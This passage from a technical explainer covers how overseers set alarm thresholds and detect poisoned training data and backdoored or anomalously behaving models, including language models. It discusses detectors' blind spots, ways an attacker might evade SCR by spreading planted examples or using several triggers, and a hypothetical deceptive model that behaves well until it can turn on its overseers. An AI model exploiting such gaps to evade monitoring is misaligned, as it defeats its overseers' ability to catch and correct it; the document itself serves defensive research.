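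On 100 million documents, the same detector would raise a million false alarms. Finding one planted document would take about 13,000 checks, or 1,100 hours, and reading every flagged document would take 83,000 hours. To keep the work constant as the dataset grows, the false-alarm rate has to fall by the same factor.

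## Setting an alarm threshold from verified examples

A detector gives each example a suspicion score, but the overseer can't tell whether a score of 7 is ordinary or alarming without knowing how the detector scores honest data. The verified examples show this, and the number of them limits how high the overseer can set the threshold.

### Turning a score into a p-value

The simplest method ranks a new example's score among the scores of the n verified examples. The rank gives the *conformal p-value*:

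p = (1 + number of verified examples that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose the new example is honest and comes from the same source as the verified ones. If no scores tie, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of scoring highest is 1/(n + 1). An overseer who flags every example with a p-value of 1% or less will therefore flag at most 1% of honest examples on average. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that this limit on false alarms holds for any detector. A bad detector will still miss more planted examples.

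With n verified examples, the p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), however suspicious the tested example is. An overseer who wants a false-alarm rate of at most one in a thousand therefore needs at least 999 verified examples to be able to flag anything. Checking that many takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

The overseer also can't set the threshold with the examples used to build the detector, because a detector usually fits those examples better than new ones. *SynthSentry* (2026), a detector of machine-written text in training data, learned what normal text looks like from 15 documents per subject. When the same documents were also used to set the threshold, the false-alarm rate on encyclopedic, legal and clinical text was 21.1% instead of the intended 5%. Lowering the target to 1% hardly changed the rate. Setting the threshold with a separate pool of 100 documents per subject brought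 the rate close to the target, although the test was small and most of the text came from templates.

### The rule of three

The guarantee for conformal p-values is an average over all the verified sets the overseer might have drawn, and the actual set may be an unlucky one. Suppose the overseer puts the threshold at the highest of the n verified scores. More than a share q of honest examples can lie above it only if all n verified examples missed the top q of the honest distribution, which has probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

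q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so the overseer can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. It also applies if the overseer fixed the threshold in advance and none of n good examples set it off. With 99 verified examples, the false-alarm rate is 1% on average but could easily be 3%. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, the overseer needs 2,995 examples, or 250 hours of checking.

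Placing the threshold lower in the ranking also leaves some uncertainty, because the true rate varies from one verified set to another. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) worked out by how much. With n verified examples and a target rate r, the true rate typically varies by about 1/√(nr) of the target. With 1,600 examples and a target of 1%, it varies by about a quarter of the target, and there is about a 3% chance that it exceeds 1.5%. Reducing the variation to a tenth of the target takes 10,000 examples.

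No calculation can improve on the rule of three without further assumptions. Suppose a method guaranteed, after n clean results, that the rate was below 2/n with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 2.5/n, n clean results would still occur about 8% of the time, so the guarantee would be wrong more often than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (Thai and Nguyen, 2026) uses this argument to show that certifying that a rate is below 20%, 10% or 5% takes at least 14, 29 or 59 clean results, respectively.

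Their study also shows that counting individual examples can overstate the evidence for a threshold. They wanted an alarm for faulty products that would work on new kinds of products. They counted product categories rather than photos, because extra photos of the same product add little evidence about new ones. Only three or four categories were available for certifying a threshold, and none of their 960 configurations could certify one. Even the largest collection could have provided at most 13 categories, and a 20% rate requires at least 14. Counting each photo separately produced thresholds in 37% to 60% of cases, but these were valid only for the mix of products already in the collection. Similarly, if an overseer wants to know how the detector will treat an eleventh contributor, a thousand verified examples from ten contributors may be little more useful than ten examples.

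### Models that have never failed a test

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule of three to a model's behaviour, using public sets of prompts meant to elicit harmful responses. If a model responds safely to all 520 prompts in one such set, its true rate of harmful responses could still be 0.57%, or one in 174. The largest set in the review has 2,100 prompts, and a model that responds safely to all of them could still have a rate of 0.14%. A model that responds harmfully once in a thousand times has a 59% chance of passing the 520-prompt test. A test needs about 3,000 prompts to catch such a model 95% of the time.

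These bounds assume that the prompts are roughly independent and resemble those the model will receive in use. A hundred rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single prompt. Even with ideal prompts, showing that failures are rarer than one in a million takes three million trials without a failure.

### Why most alarms are false when poison is rare

The detector in the earlier example caught 90% of the 250 planted examples at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and only about one flag in 45 was right. Catching all 250 would raise the share of correct flags to only 250 / (250 + 9,998) = 2.4%. Honest examples outnumber planted ones by about 4,000 to one, so the false-alarm rate has to fall to about one in 4,000 before half of the flags are right. The table shows how many verified examples this takes, assuming that the detector catches every planted example.

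| False-alarm rate | Honest examples flagged | Share of flags that are right | Verified examples for this rate on average | Verified examples for 95% confidence | Hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,998 | 2.4% | 99 | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% | 999 | 2,995 | 250 |
| 0.025% | 250 | 50% | 3,999 | 11,982 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 71% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 2,500 |

False alarms matter less if people will read every flagged example anyway. The overseer then wants to minimize the total amount of checking, which includes both the verified set and the flags. With the threshold at the highest verified score, the expected total is

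n + 250 + 999,750/(n + 1)

The total checking time is lowest when n is about 1,000, the square root of the number of honest examples. The overseer checks about 1,000 examples to set the threshold and then 1,250 flagged ones, which takes 187 hours in all and finds every planted example. The random audit described earlier takes 1,000 hours for a 95% chance of finding one. But the 187-hour figure is the best case, because it requires every planted example to score higher than all the verified ones.

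### Correcting for a million tests

If the overseer wants to delete flagged examples without reading them, the number of wrong flags needs a firmer limit. The strictest choice is to allow at most a 5% chance of even one false alarm across all million tests. Because the chances can add up, each test can have at most a 1 in 20 million chance of a false alarm. Setting a threshold that strict takes about 20 million verified examples, 20 times the size of the dataset.

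A milder choice is to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of flags that are wrong. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. To keep the rate at or below f, it sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most f·k/m, and flags the first k examples. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still limits the false discovery rate with conformal p-values, even though these all depend on the same verified set.

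The lowest possible p-value again limits what the procedure can find. As Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, point out, b bad examples can only be sure of qualifying on their own if

n + 1 ≥ m / (f·b)

For 250 planted examples in a million and f = 10%, this gives 40,000 verified examples, or about 3,300 hours of work. If the overseer drew that many at random from the million, about ten would be planted, so the checkers would probably discover the attack before the detector had a threshold. For 50 planted examples, the overseer would need 200,000 verified examples. Splitting the million into smaller batches doesn't help, because the formula depends only on the share of bad examples.

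The procedure can flag nothing even when the evidence is fairly good. With 9,999 verified examples and a target false discovery rate of 10%, it flags examples only if at least 1,000 tie for the lowest p-value. On average only 350 will, of which 250 are planted, so it almost always flags nothing. If it flagged all 350, 71% of the flags would be correct. For an overseer who can accept a false discovery rate of 40%, 9,999 verified examples would be enough.

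Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated this effect exactly for 1,000 tests, 1,000 verified examples and f = 10%. If the tests include ten bad examples, a perfect detector finds them all, but if they include only five, it finds 3.1% of them on average. Adding verified examples can lower the best possible detection rate. With five bad examples, the rate falls from 36% with 1,750 verified examples to 33% with 1,998, then rises to 100% with 1,999.

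The problem is worse with real detectors, which are imperfect. In simulations with 1,000 verified examples and 1,000 test examples, ten of them bad, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 found only 10% of the bad examples on average, and one with an AUROC of 0.95 found less than 1%. AUROC is a poor guide here because it covers the whole range of scores, while only the most extreme scores matter when bad examples are rare. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.9, on batches in which 5% of the examples were bad. One found 49.5% of the bad examples and the other found 0.02%.

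Bad luck in drawing the verified set is a problem here too. In another of their simulations with 1,000 verified examples, the expected share of wrong flags exceeded the 10% limit for 31% of the verified sets. Bates and colleagues developed a correction that protects against this, but it reduced the share of bad examples found from 56% to 0.1%. With 5,000 verified examples, it reduced that share only from 61% to 48%.

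An overseer might only want to know whether the dataset contains anything bad. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine many p-values into one test, can raise too many false alarms here, because an unusual verified set shifts all the p-values in the same direction. Bates and colleagues showed that when there are three times as many tests as verified examples, a version meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. With a thousand verified examples and a million tests, their formula gives a false alarm rate of about 48%.

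Trying several thresholds on the same verified examples is also multiple testing. Thai and Nguyen corrected for up to 120 comparisons (20 candidate thresholds, three target rates and two ways of counting). This raised the minimum number of clean results needed to support a 5% target rate from 59 to 152.

### Getting more out of a small verified set

Several recent papers try to work with very few verified examples. Thai and Nguyen tested thresholds set from only four normal photos per product, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 20%. Their test covered 15 product categories and five random choices of photos. When they added noise to the test photos but not to the four normal ones, the false-alarm rate rose to 34.1%. On a second benchmark the rate stayed below the target, so the effect of such a mismatch is hard to predict.

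Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, studied a way to get p-values below the usual minimum of 1/(n + 1). The method replaces each p-value with a random number between that value and the next lower step. In a simulation with 50 verified examples and a threshold of 5%, this raised the detection rate from 37.1% to 41.9%, compared with 44.1% for a test that used the exact honest distribution. With 500 verified examples, it made almost no difference.

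The random numbers contain no information about which of the top-scoring examples are bad. Giving the smallest numbers to the highest scores breaks the guarantee. When Deng and Fu tried this with 19 verified examples and 1,000 tests, the false discovery rate was 31% to 36%, against a target of 5%.

Another approach is to add data that nobody has checked. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) combines a small verified set with a larger synthetic or unchecked one. On three standard datasets, including one of credit card transactions, this method found more outliers than using the verified data alone and kept the error rate near its target. The gain depends on the quality of the extra data. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) instead starts with a large reference set that may contain a few bad examples, and has people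 check only the set's highest-scoring examples.

### Assuming a shape for the scores

If honest scores follow a bell curve, a few examples are enough to estimate its centre and width, and the overseer can calculate the threshold for any false-alarm rate. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, do this in a detector of poisoned images, with 30 verified images per class. Their formula is

threshold = x̄ + t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

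where x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the verified scores. The factor t comes from the Student-t distribution, which allows for the error in estimating both from so few examples. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and n = 30, t is 2.46 and the threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking the same 30 examples can't give a rate below 3.2%.

The formula works for much lower rates too. A rate of one in 40,000 puts the threshold about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. Setting it there takes 30 verified examples and two and a half hours, instead of 40,000 examples and 3,300 hours.

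The difference comes entirely from the assumption, because 30 examples give almost no information about scores that only one honest example in 40,000 reaches. Suppose one honest example in 200 is of a rare kind, such as a response in an unusual language, and scores far above the rest. There is an 86% chance that none of the 30 verified examples is of this kind. If none is, the detector will flag all of the roughly 5,000 such examples in a million, instead of the 25 false alarms expected from the formula. At a target of 1%, the same mistake would raise the false-alarm rate only to about 1.5%. Assuming a shape for the score distribution is therefore much riskier at very low false-alarm rates, where the overseer most needs the assumption.

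In Yang and colleagues' tests on a dataset with ten classes, the false-alarm rate averaged 1.96% and reached 5.94% for one attack. These are shares of all the clean images, but the detector applies its threshold only to classes that already look suspicious. If all the false alarms came from one class, the detector flagged about a fifth of that class's clean images on average. When Yang and colleagues applied the threshold to every class, the false-alarm rate averaged between 47% and 63% on their three datasets. They attribute this to the detector using the images under inspection to select what it measures, which can raise those images' scores even when they are clean. Ranking wouldn't solve this, because it also requires the detector to treat verified and new examples the same way.

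## Finding poisoned training examples with a small verified set

A threshold helps only if planted examples score higher than clean ones. Researchers have tried several ways to compute such a score, and the early methods used no verified data.

### Detectors that use only the untrusted data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry applied robust statistics to a network's internal *features*, the numbers it computes from an input before producing an answer. A trigger may cover only a few pixels and hardly change the image, but a network that has learned the backdoor relies on those pixels, so they have a large effect on its features. The method trains a network on the suspect data, then goes through one class at a time and removes the examples whose features lie farthest out in the direction of greatest variation, though the overseer has to guess how many to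 remove.

Checking each class separately makes planted examples easier to detect. CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset with 50,000 small training photographs in ten equal classes. If an attacker adds a trigger to 1% of the photographs and gives those 500 the same label, they make up about 9% of the class with that label. By the variance test described earlier, they would have to be about 10 standard deviations from the honest average to stand out in the whole dataset, but only about 3.3 to stand out in their class.

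But the direction of greatest variation can be the wrong one. Suppose honest features have a variance of 100 in one direction, perhaps because some photographs are much brighter than others, and a variance of 1 in another. If the trigger moves a tenth of the class by 4 in the second direction, the variance there rises only to about 2.4, and the method still uses the first. SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong and colleagues published in 2021, estimates how honest features vary together, using a robust method that a minority of planted examples can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that honest examples have a variance of 1 in every direction, which makes the trigger's direction stand out with its variance of 2.4.

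SPECTRE still misses many planted images. Yang and colleagues, whose detector SCR appeared in the discussion of thresholds, compared it with SPECTRE and seven other methods. They gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of planted images, which a real overseer wouldn't know. It found an average of 86% of the planted images on CIFAR-10, but only 66% on two datasets with more classes, and 17% for one attack.

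### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that without some assumption about the honest data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally, so a better algorithm alone can't fully solve the problem of finding poisoned examples.

Suppose that 250 of the million examples in the running case contain an unusual sign-off, and that their responses are always in German. An attacker may have planted them, or they may come from an honest contributor who always signs off that way and wants answers in German. The dataset is identical in both cases, so a method that uses only the dataset must give the same result in both. This is the same kind of tie as between two identical clumps of data, except that here the planted examples can be a tiny minority.

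Detectors that use no verified data therefore have to assume something about backdoors. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A common alternative is to assume that networks learn planted examples unusually quickly because the trigger is an easy clue. In *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a defence based on this assumption against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The *attack success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger on which the backdoor still works, was below 6% for six of the attacks and above 80% for the other five.

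Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use a more careful version of the same idea. They add up how uncertain the network's predictions are for each image over many rounds of training, then train a new network only on the images with high totals. Some subtle attacks got past this selection alone, so they also make the network partly unlearn the images with uncertain predictions, which widens the gap in uncertainty between clean and planted images. They report that the full method stopped every attack they tried. They avoid verified data because checking it takes manual effort, but their method depends on planted images being easy to learn.

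A verified set is evidence about which features occur naturally, but a small one provides little evidence about rare features. If the German sign-off occurs in one honest example in 4,000, a verified set of 300 has a 93% chance of not containing it. The overseer then couldn't tell from the verified set alone whether the 250 examples were planted, and somebody would have to read them.

### How SCR uses verified images

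SCR first rebuilds each image's features as a weighted average of the features of verified images in the same class, choosing the weights for each image to make the match as close as possible. A photograph of a white cat on a dark sofa might be rebuilt mostly from verified white cats and verified cats on sofas. Detection depends heavily on these weights. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, detection fell from 99.8% to 44.4% when Yang and colleagues used the plain average of all the verified images in the class, and to zero when they used only the closest one.

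The method then subtracts the rebuilt features from the real ones. Even clean images leave a remainder, because 30 verified photographs can't reproduce every detail of another. But that remainder varies from one clean image to the next, whereas a trigger tends to shift the features of every poisoned image in the same direction.

SCR therefore checks each class for a shift that many of the leftovers share. If the shift is weak, it leaves the class alone. Otherwise, it scores each image by how far its leftover points in that direction and sets the threshold using the scores of the verified images. Scoring images by the size of the leftover instead reduced detection to 25.5% on Tiny ImageNet and 16.0% on CIFAR-100. So most planted images aren't unusually far from the honest ones and can be detected only by the direction they share.

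### What the tests found

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other two datasets, with 30 verified images per class. The table gives averages over the attacks.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Verified images | SCR: detection | SCR: false alarms | SPECTRE: detection | SPECTRE: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 300 | 99.7% | 2.0% | 86.0% | 3.1% |
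| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 3,000 | 99.9% | 0.4% | 65.6% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 66.1% | 0.3% |

SCR found at least 98% of the planted images in every test, while each of the eight other detectors failed against at least one attack on each dataset. SCR's average detection stayed above 98.9% with four different network designs. When Yang and colleagues ran SCR on the original datasets, with nothing planted, it flagged no class and removed no images.

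Removing the flagged images also removed the backdoor. The attack succeeded 0.5% of the time on networks trained from scratch on the remaining CIFAR-10 images, compared with 94% when the researchers instead removed the same number of images from each class at random.

As with CIFAR-10, the false alarms may all have fallen in the attacked class. If so, SCR discarded more than 40% of that class's clean images on CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 images, and a similar share on Tiny ImageNet. This did little harm to the retrained networks' accuracy, but an overseer who wanted to inspect the flagged images would have to look through a large part of a class.

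One of the attacks, Adap-Blend, was designed to defeat detectors that rely on planted images forming a separate group in the features. It adds some images that have the trigger but keep their correct label, which blurs the difference between planted and honest images. SCR found 98.6% of the planted images on CIFAR-10 and a similar or higher share on the other datasets. But Adap-Blend was published three years before SCR, so this doesn't test SCR against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker might spread the planted examples over many classes, or use several triggers that cause shifts in different directions, because SCR needs a strong shared shift within one class. Yang and colleagues built SCR for attacks with a single target class and leave attacks with several targets to future work.

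### How the number of verified examples grows

Yang and colleagues varied the number of verified images per class from 3 to 50. Very small sets worked worse because they covered too little of the class's normal variety and made the threshold unreliable. Detection mostly levelled off at around 30 images per class, though larger sets continued to reduce false alarms.

At 30 verified examples per class, the total depends on the number of classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images, but CIFAR-100 needs ten times as many verified ones. Verifying the 300, 3,000 and 6,000 examples in the table would take 25, 250 and 500 hours at five minutes each. If the overseer's million fine-tuning examples fell into ten kinds, 300 verified examples would be enough by this rule, even if the dataset grew to a hundred million.

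That is probably too optimistic, because the planted images in these tests always made up about a tenth or more of their class. In the running case, 250 planted examples make up only 0.25% of a category of 100,000. There is no evidence that SCR can find a shift that so few examples share.

The argument by Khaddaj and colleagues suggests a limit on how small the verified set can be. Suppose a fraction s of the examples in one category share a suspicious feature, and the overseer wants to know whether it is natural. By the rule of three, ruling out a natural origin with 95% confidence takes about 3/s verified examples from that category, none of which has the feature. For s = 10% this gives 30, which is also where SCR's detection leveled off, although that may be a coincidence.

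Now suppose there are N examples in c categories of equal size, and all m planted examples are in one of them. Then s = cm/N, and since the overseer doesn't know which category is affected, the total is

c · 3/s = c · 3N/(cm) = 3N/m

Dividing the data into more categories doesn't change the total number of examples the overseer has to verify. The planted examples stand out more in their own category, but the overseer has to verify examples in all the others too. The total is the number of random checks needed to find one planted example, which is 12,000 when 250 in a million examples are planted.

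So unless the overseer assumes something more, proving that a rare feature is planted takes at least as much work with a verified set as with a random audit. A verified set can still save a lot of time, since a detector could use those 12,000 examples to find nearly all the planted ones, whereas the audit would find about three. A person who reads a flagged example can often see what is wrong with it without any statistics. In those cases, the detector only has to rank the planted examples near the top, and far fewer verified examples may be enough.

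### Repairing a model with clean images

Other methods use verified data to repair a network that already has a backdoor. They prune or retrain the parts that seem responsible, without identifying the planted examples. Researchers usually give these methods 5% of the training set as clean data, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues tested four of these methods against the same eleven attacks. The repairs lowered the average attack success rate from 97% to between 12% and 55%, depending on the method. The best of the four also reduced accuracy on normal images from 92% to 86%. SCR used about an eighth as many verified images and left a success rate below 1%, although it was tested on a different set of attacks and the network had to be retrained from scratch. The way a method uses its verified examples seems to matter more than their number.

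Xu and colleagues' own method replaces the verified images with CLIP, a publicly available model trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP can estimate how well a label fits an image without further training, and the method flags images whose labels CLIP rates as very unlikely. It also flags images that the network under inspection learns too easily, to catch attacks that leave the labels correct. It then retrains the network on the images that pass both tests and makes it unlearn the most suspicious images. The average attack success rate fell to 0.2%.

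Three of the four repair methods also worked better with the images that passed both tests than with the 2,500 verified images. Xu and colleagues think this is because about 70% of the training set, or some 35,000 images, passed. A large set that is almost clean can therefore be more useful than a small verified one.

This works only if the outside model is accurate on the subject. On photographs of house numbers, CLIP gave the right digit 13% of the time, barely better than guessing, and one attack still succeeded every time. CLIP was also trained on unchecked web data. When Xu and colleagues put a backdoor in CLIP, their method still removed the other network's backdoor without passing on CLIP's, even when both had the same trigger and target. But they tried this only with a simple, fixed patch, which the second test can catch without CLIP.

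### Filters for language-model training data

Fine-tuning examples for a language model have no fixed classes, since the response can be any text. One example may combine a coding question with medical advice, so it isn't obvious which verified examples SCR should use to rebuild it. Most methods for text compare examples with a verified reference set in other ways, and that set is often made up of examples known to be bad instead of good.

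Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, hid 97 unsafe conversations among about 41,700 harmless ones. An existing safety classifier picked out fewer than 200 candidates, and people checked these to get a small set of verified unsafe conversations. The method then computed how training on each conversation would change the model's weights, and ranked the conversations by how similar that change was to the effect of the verified set. The top 100 contained 53% of the planted conversations. In a second dataset with more openly harmful responses, the top 100 contained 86% of the unsafe conversations.

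The false-alarm rate was only about 0.12%. At the same rates, the overseer in the running case would spend roughly 110 hours reading about 1,300 flagged examples and would find about 130 of the 250 planted ones. The other 120 might still be enough for an attack, since Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 to install a backdoor by fine-tuning. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues removed the top 100 examples from the first dataset and retrained, the rate of unsafe responses fell only from 93% to 87%, compared with 67% for a model that had seen none of the planted examples. In the second dataset, the rate fell from 50% to 5%. These rates are rough because the tests used only 30 prompts for the first dataset and 20 for the second.

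An off-the-shelf safety classifier, which needed no verified examples from the overseer, did nearly as well on the first dataset, finding 47%, and slightly better on the second. A reference set is more useful for problems that no classifier covers. Pan and colleagues also hid 150 examples with a gender bias about occupations among 10,000 others. With 50 biased responses as the reference, the top 100 results included 61 to 67 of the hidden examples.

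*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li et al., 2025) looks for training examples that seem harmless but make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Its reference set contains harmful requests, each paired once with a refusal and once with a harmful answer. The method finds the layer of the model that most affects refusals, then scores each training example by how much closer its features at that layer are to those of the harmful answers than to those of the refusals. Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples from an ordinary dataset raised its rate of harmful answers from 3.5% to 39%, compared with 18.5% for 1,000 random examples. The score therefore identifies risky examples, but filtering them out of other datasets reduced harmful answers by at most about six percentage points more than random filtering did.

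When Min and colleagues looked for reversed labels in preference data, detection levelled off at about 50 verified comparisons for the bias towards length and about 100 for flattery. Their verified set could also mislead the detector even when its labels were correct. They normally used comparisons in which the better response was also short. When they used comparisons in which the better response was long, the AUROC for detecting the bias towards length fell to 0.20, much worse than guessing, because these comparisons made the reversed labels look like good ones.

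Even the verified set that worked best shifted the results towards its own bias. After Min and colleagues corrected the labels the method flagged, the reward model's accuracy rose from 50% to 64% on comparisons where the better response was short, but fell from 45% to 38% where it was long. An overseer who verifies only one kind of good example may therefore replace one bias with another.

None of these three studies tested a backdoor with a hidden trigger. A reference set of unsafe responses can't help much with one, because the overseer doesn't know what the planted behaviour is. *GradSentry* (2026) targets backdoors in fine-tuning data without a verified set. It computes how each example would change the model's weights and flags examples whose changes are more evenly spread in strength, a pattern observed in planted examples. It sets its threshold from the dataset, so it depends on an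 assumption about backdoors, as the image detectors without verified data do. For preference data, *SAFER* notes that most work on poisoning shows that models are vulnerable and doesn't study detection systematically. There is therefore no figure yet for text backdoors comparable to the 30 verified examples per class.

Filtering can also fail when no small group of examples causes the unwanted behaviour. An earlier method reduced one such behaviour by 63% by deleting the 30,000 preference comparisons most associated with it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the same method to a model's tendency to agree with its users. Deleting 60,000 comparisons didn't reduce the tendency, which suggests that it came from a slight bias across much of the data.

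## Flagging abnormal behaviour in a trained model

Even a good filter lets some planted examples through, so the overseer may still end up with a model that usually behaves well and occasionally does something harmful. Checking the model's outputs isn't enough, because an output can look right and still come from a process the overseer wouldn't trust. For example, an image classifier may label a photograph "airplane" because of the wings in it, or because of a small patch that an attacker put in the corner.

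Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for differences in how a model processes its inputs. Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the task as having three parts: a model, a set of trusted inputs on which it is assumed to behave normally, and a supply of untrusted inputs. The detector has to decide whether the model handles each untrusted input in the normal way. It may see untrusted inputs in advance, but without labels showing which are abnormal, because with those labels the overseer could train an ordinary classifier.

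Nobody can check directly that the model handled the verified inputs for the right reasons. The overseer has to infer this, perhaps from knowing that a question was easy or that the input couldn't have contained a trigger. As Jenner notes, abnormal mechanisms also have no accepted definition, so each detection method in effect uses its own.

### Why researchers test detectors on backdoors

The most worrying case is a model that behaves well during training and then turns against its overseers once it can succeed. Researchers can't produce such models on demand, so they study models with planted backdoors instead. These models also misbehave only rarely, and a single failure could be serious. Because the researchers know which inputs contain the backdoor's trigger, they can measure how many of those inputs a detector catches.

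Jenner points out that training explicitly teaches a backdoored model its bad behaviour, whereas a deceptive model would misbehave for the first time when it had the opportunity. Training on the bad behaviour may well leave a separate mechanism in the weights that links the trigger to the response, which should make the backdoor easier to detect. Some defences also work only against backdoors. For example, fine-tuning on verified data often weakens a backdoor, but it would only give a deceptive model more of the training in which it already behaves well.

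A model might also behave well on verified inputs only because it expects people to check them, in which case the detector would learn that this strategic reasoning is normal. Jenner hopes that something will still change when the model misbehaves, because its output will then depend on judging that it can succeed, which it never did in training. Experiments with backdoors can't show whether a detector would notice that change.

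### Measuring distance from the verified examples

The simplest detectors record the model's features at some layer for each verified input and measure how far the features of a new input lie from them. The usual measure is the *Mahalanobis distance* D:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new input's features, μ is the verified average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together. The formula measures distance in standard deviations, separately for each direction. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9, because the second point goes against the positive correlation.

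Estimating Σ takes many examples. Each layer of Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B, two openly available language models, has 4,096 features, so Σ has about 8.4 million separate entries. With 300 verified examples, the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 3,797 of the 4,096 directions, and the formula divides by that variance. The overseer therefore has to use a cruder fit. One option is *shrinkage*, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix that has some variance in every direction. Another is to ignore every direction in which the verified examples don't vary, but the detector then misses anything abnormal in those directions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses this second option for one of its detectors because its datasets were small compared with the number of features.

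Even 8,192 verified examples, twice the number of features, give a poor fit. If the data are Gaussian, the examples used for the fit have an average D² of 4,096, the value an accurate fit would give, but new normal examples average about 8,200. An overseer who set the threshold using the same examples as the fit would flag almost every new example.

More verified examples would fix the estimate of Σ, but a small abnormality can still be hard to detect among thousands of features. With Σ known exactly, the D² of a normal input has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91. Shifting an input by s standard deviations in one direction adds s² to its D² on average. Raising D² by three of its standard deviations therefore takes an s of about 16, whereas an s of 3 would be enough if the overseer knew which direction to check.

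### Easy verified questions and hard test questions

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on models with a known quirk. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice or a similar character, and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob or a similar character. For example, one faulty rule adds one to the first digit of a sum, so that 12 + 14 = 36.

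The verified examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used only Alice-like names. The test examples came from the hardest quarter and used names absent from the verified set. An overseer would face much the same problem, since people can check answers to easy questions but most need a detector for answers they can't check.

The best detector was a version of SPECTRE that rescales the features using the verified examples, then looks for unusual variation in the unlabelled test examples. The table gives its AUROC after combining the scores from all layers.

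| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (four tasks for Mistral, five for Llama) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Populations of cities | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 1.00 | 0.62 (quirk not learned) |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.81 | 0.57 (quirk not learned) |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 (quirk not learned) |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.79 |

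The averages understate how well the detector worked on Llama. On three of the ten tasks, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, so there was probably nothing abnormal to find. Without those three, the detector's average on Llama is about 0.90. But Llama did learn the faulty rule for populations, and the detector did barely better than guessing on that task, although it was perfect on the same task with Mistral. None of the other detectors worked reliably on every task and model either.

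EleutherAI, which ran the study, found that detection depended mainly on how far apart the Alice and Bob prompts lay in the model's features, and they lay closer together in Llama. The group concluded that a model can develop important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect, and it gave the work a lower priority.

A high AUROC in these tests doesn't prove that a detector found the faulty reasoning. On one arithmetic task, Mistral barely learned the faulty rule and the detector still scored 1.00, perhaps because it responded to the kind of name in the prompt. In an earlier version of the datasets, Alice and Bob were the only names, and a standard Mahalanobis detector did better on most tasks, sometimes much better.

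The averages of 0.94 and 0.79 also depend on seeing the test data in advance. With only the verified examples, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Seeing the test data in advance helps most when abnormal inputs are common, because rare ones hardly change the variance. A detector that needs many abnormal cases to learn from cannot catch a model the first time it does something catastrophic.

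Even an AUROC of 0.94 is too low for monitoring a model that handles many inputs. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 45% of the abnormal inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would catch about 12%.

Most detectors make the same mistakes, which may limit the benefit of combining them. Johnston and colleagues compared scores across tasks and layers and found correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between Mahalanobis distance and other detectors based on the same features. Detectors that measured how much each part of the model contributed to the answer were more independent, with a correlation of about 0.6, but simply combining them with the others didn't improve the results.

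### Asking whether a verified example explains the output

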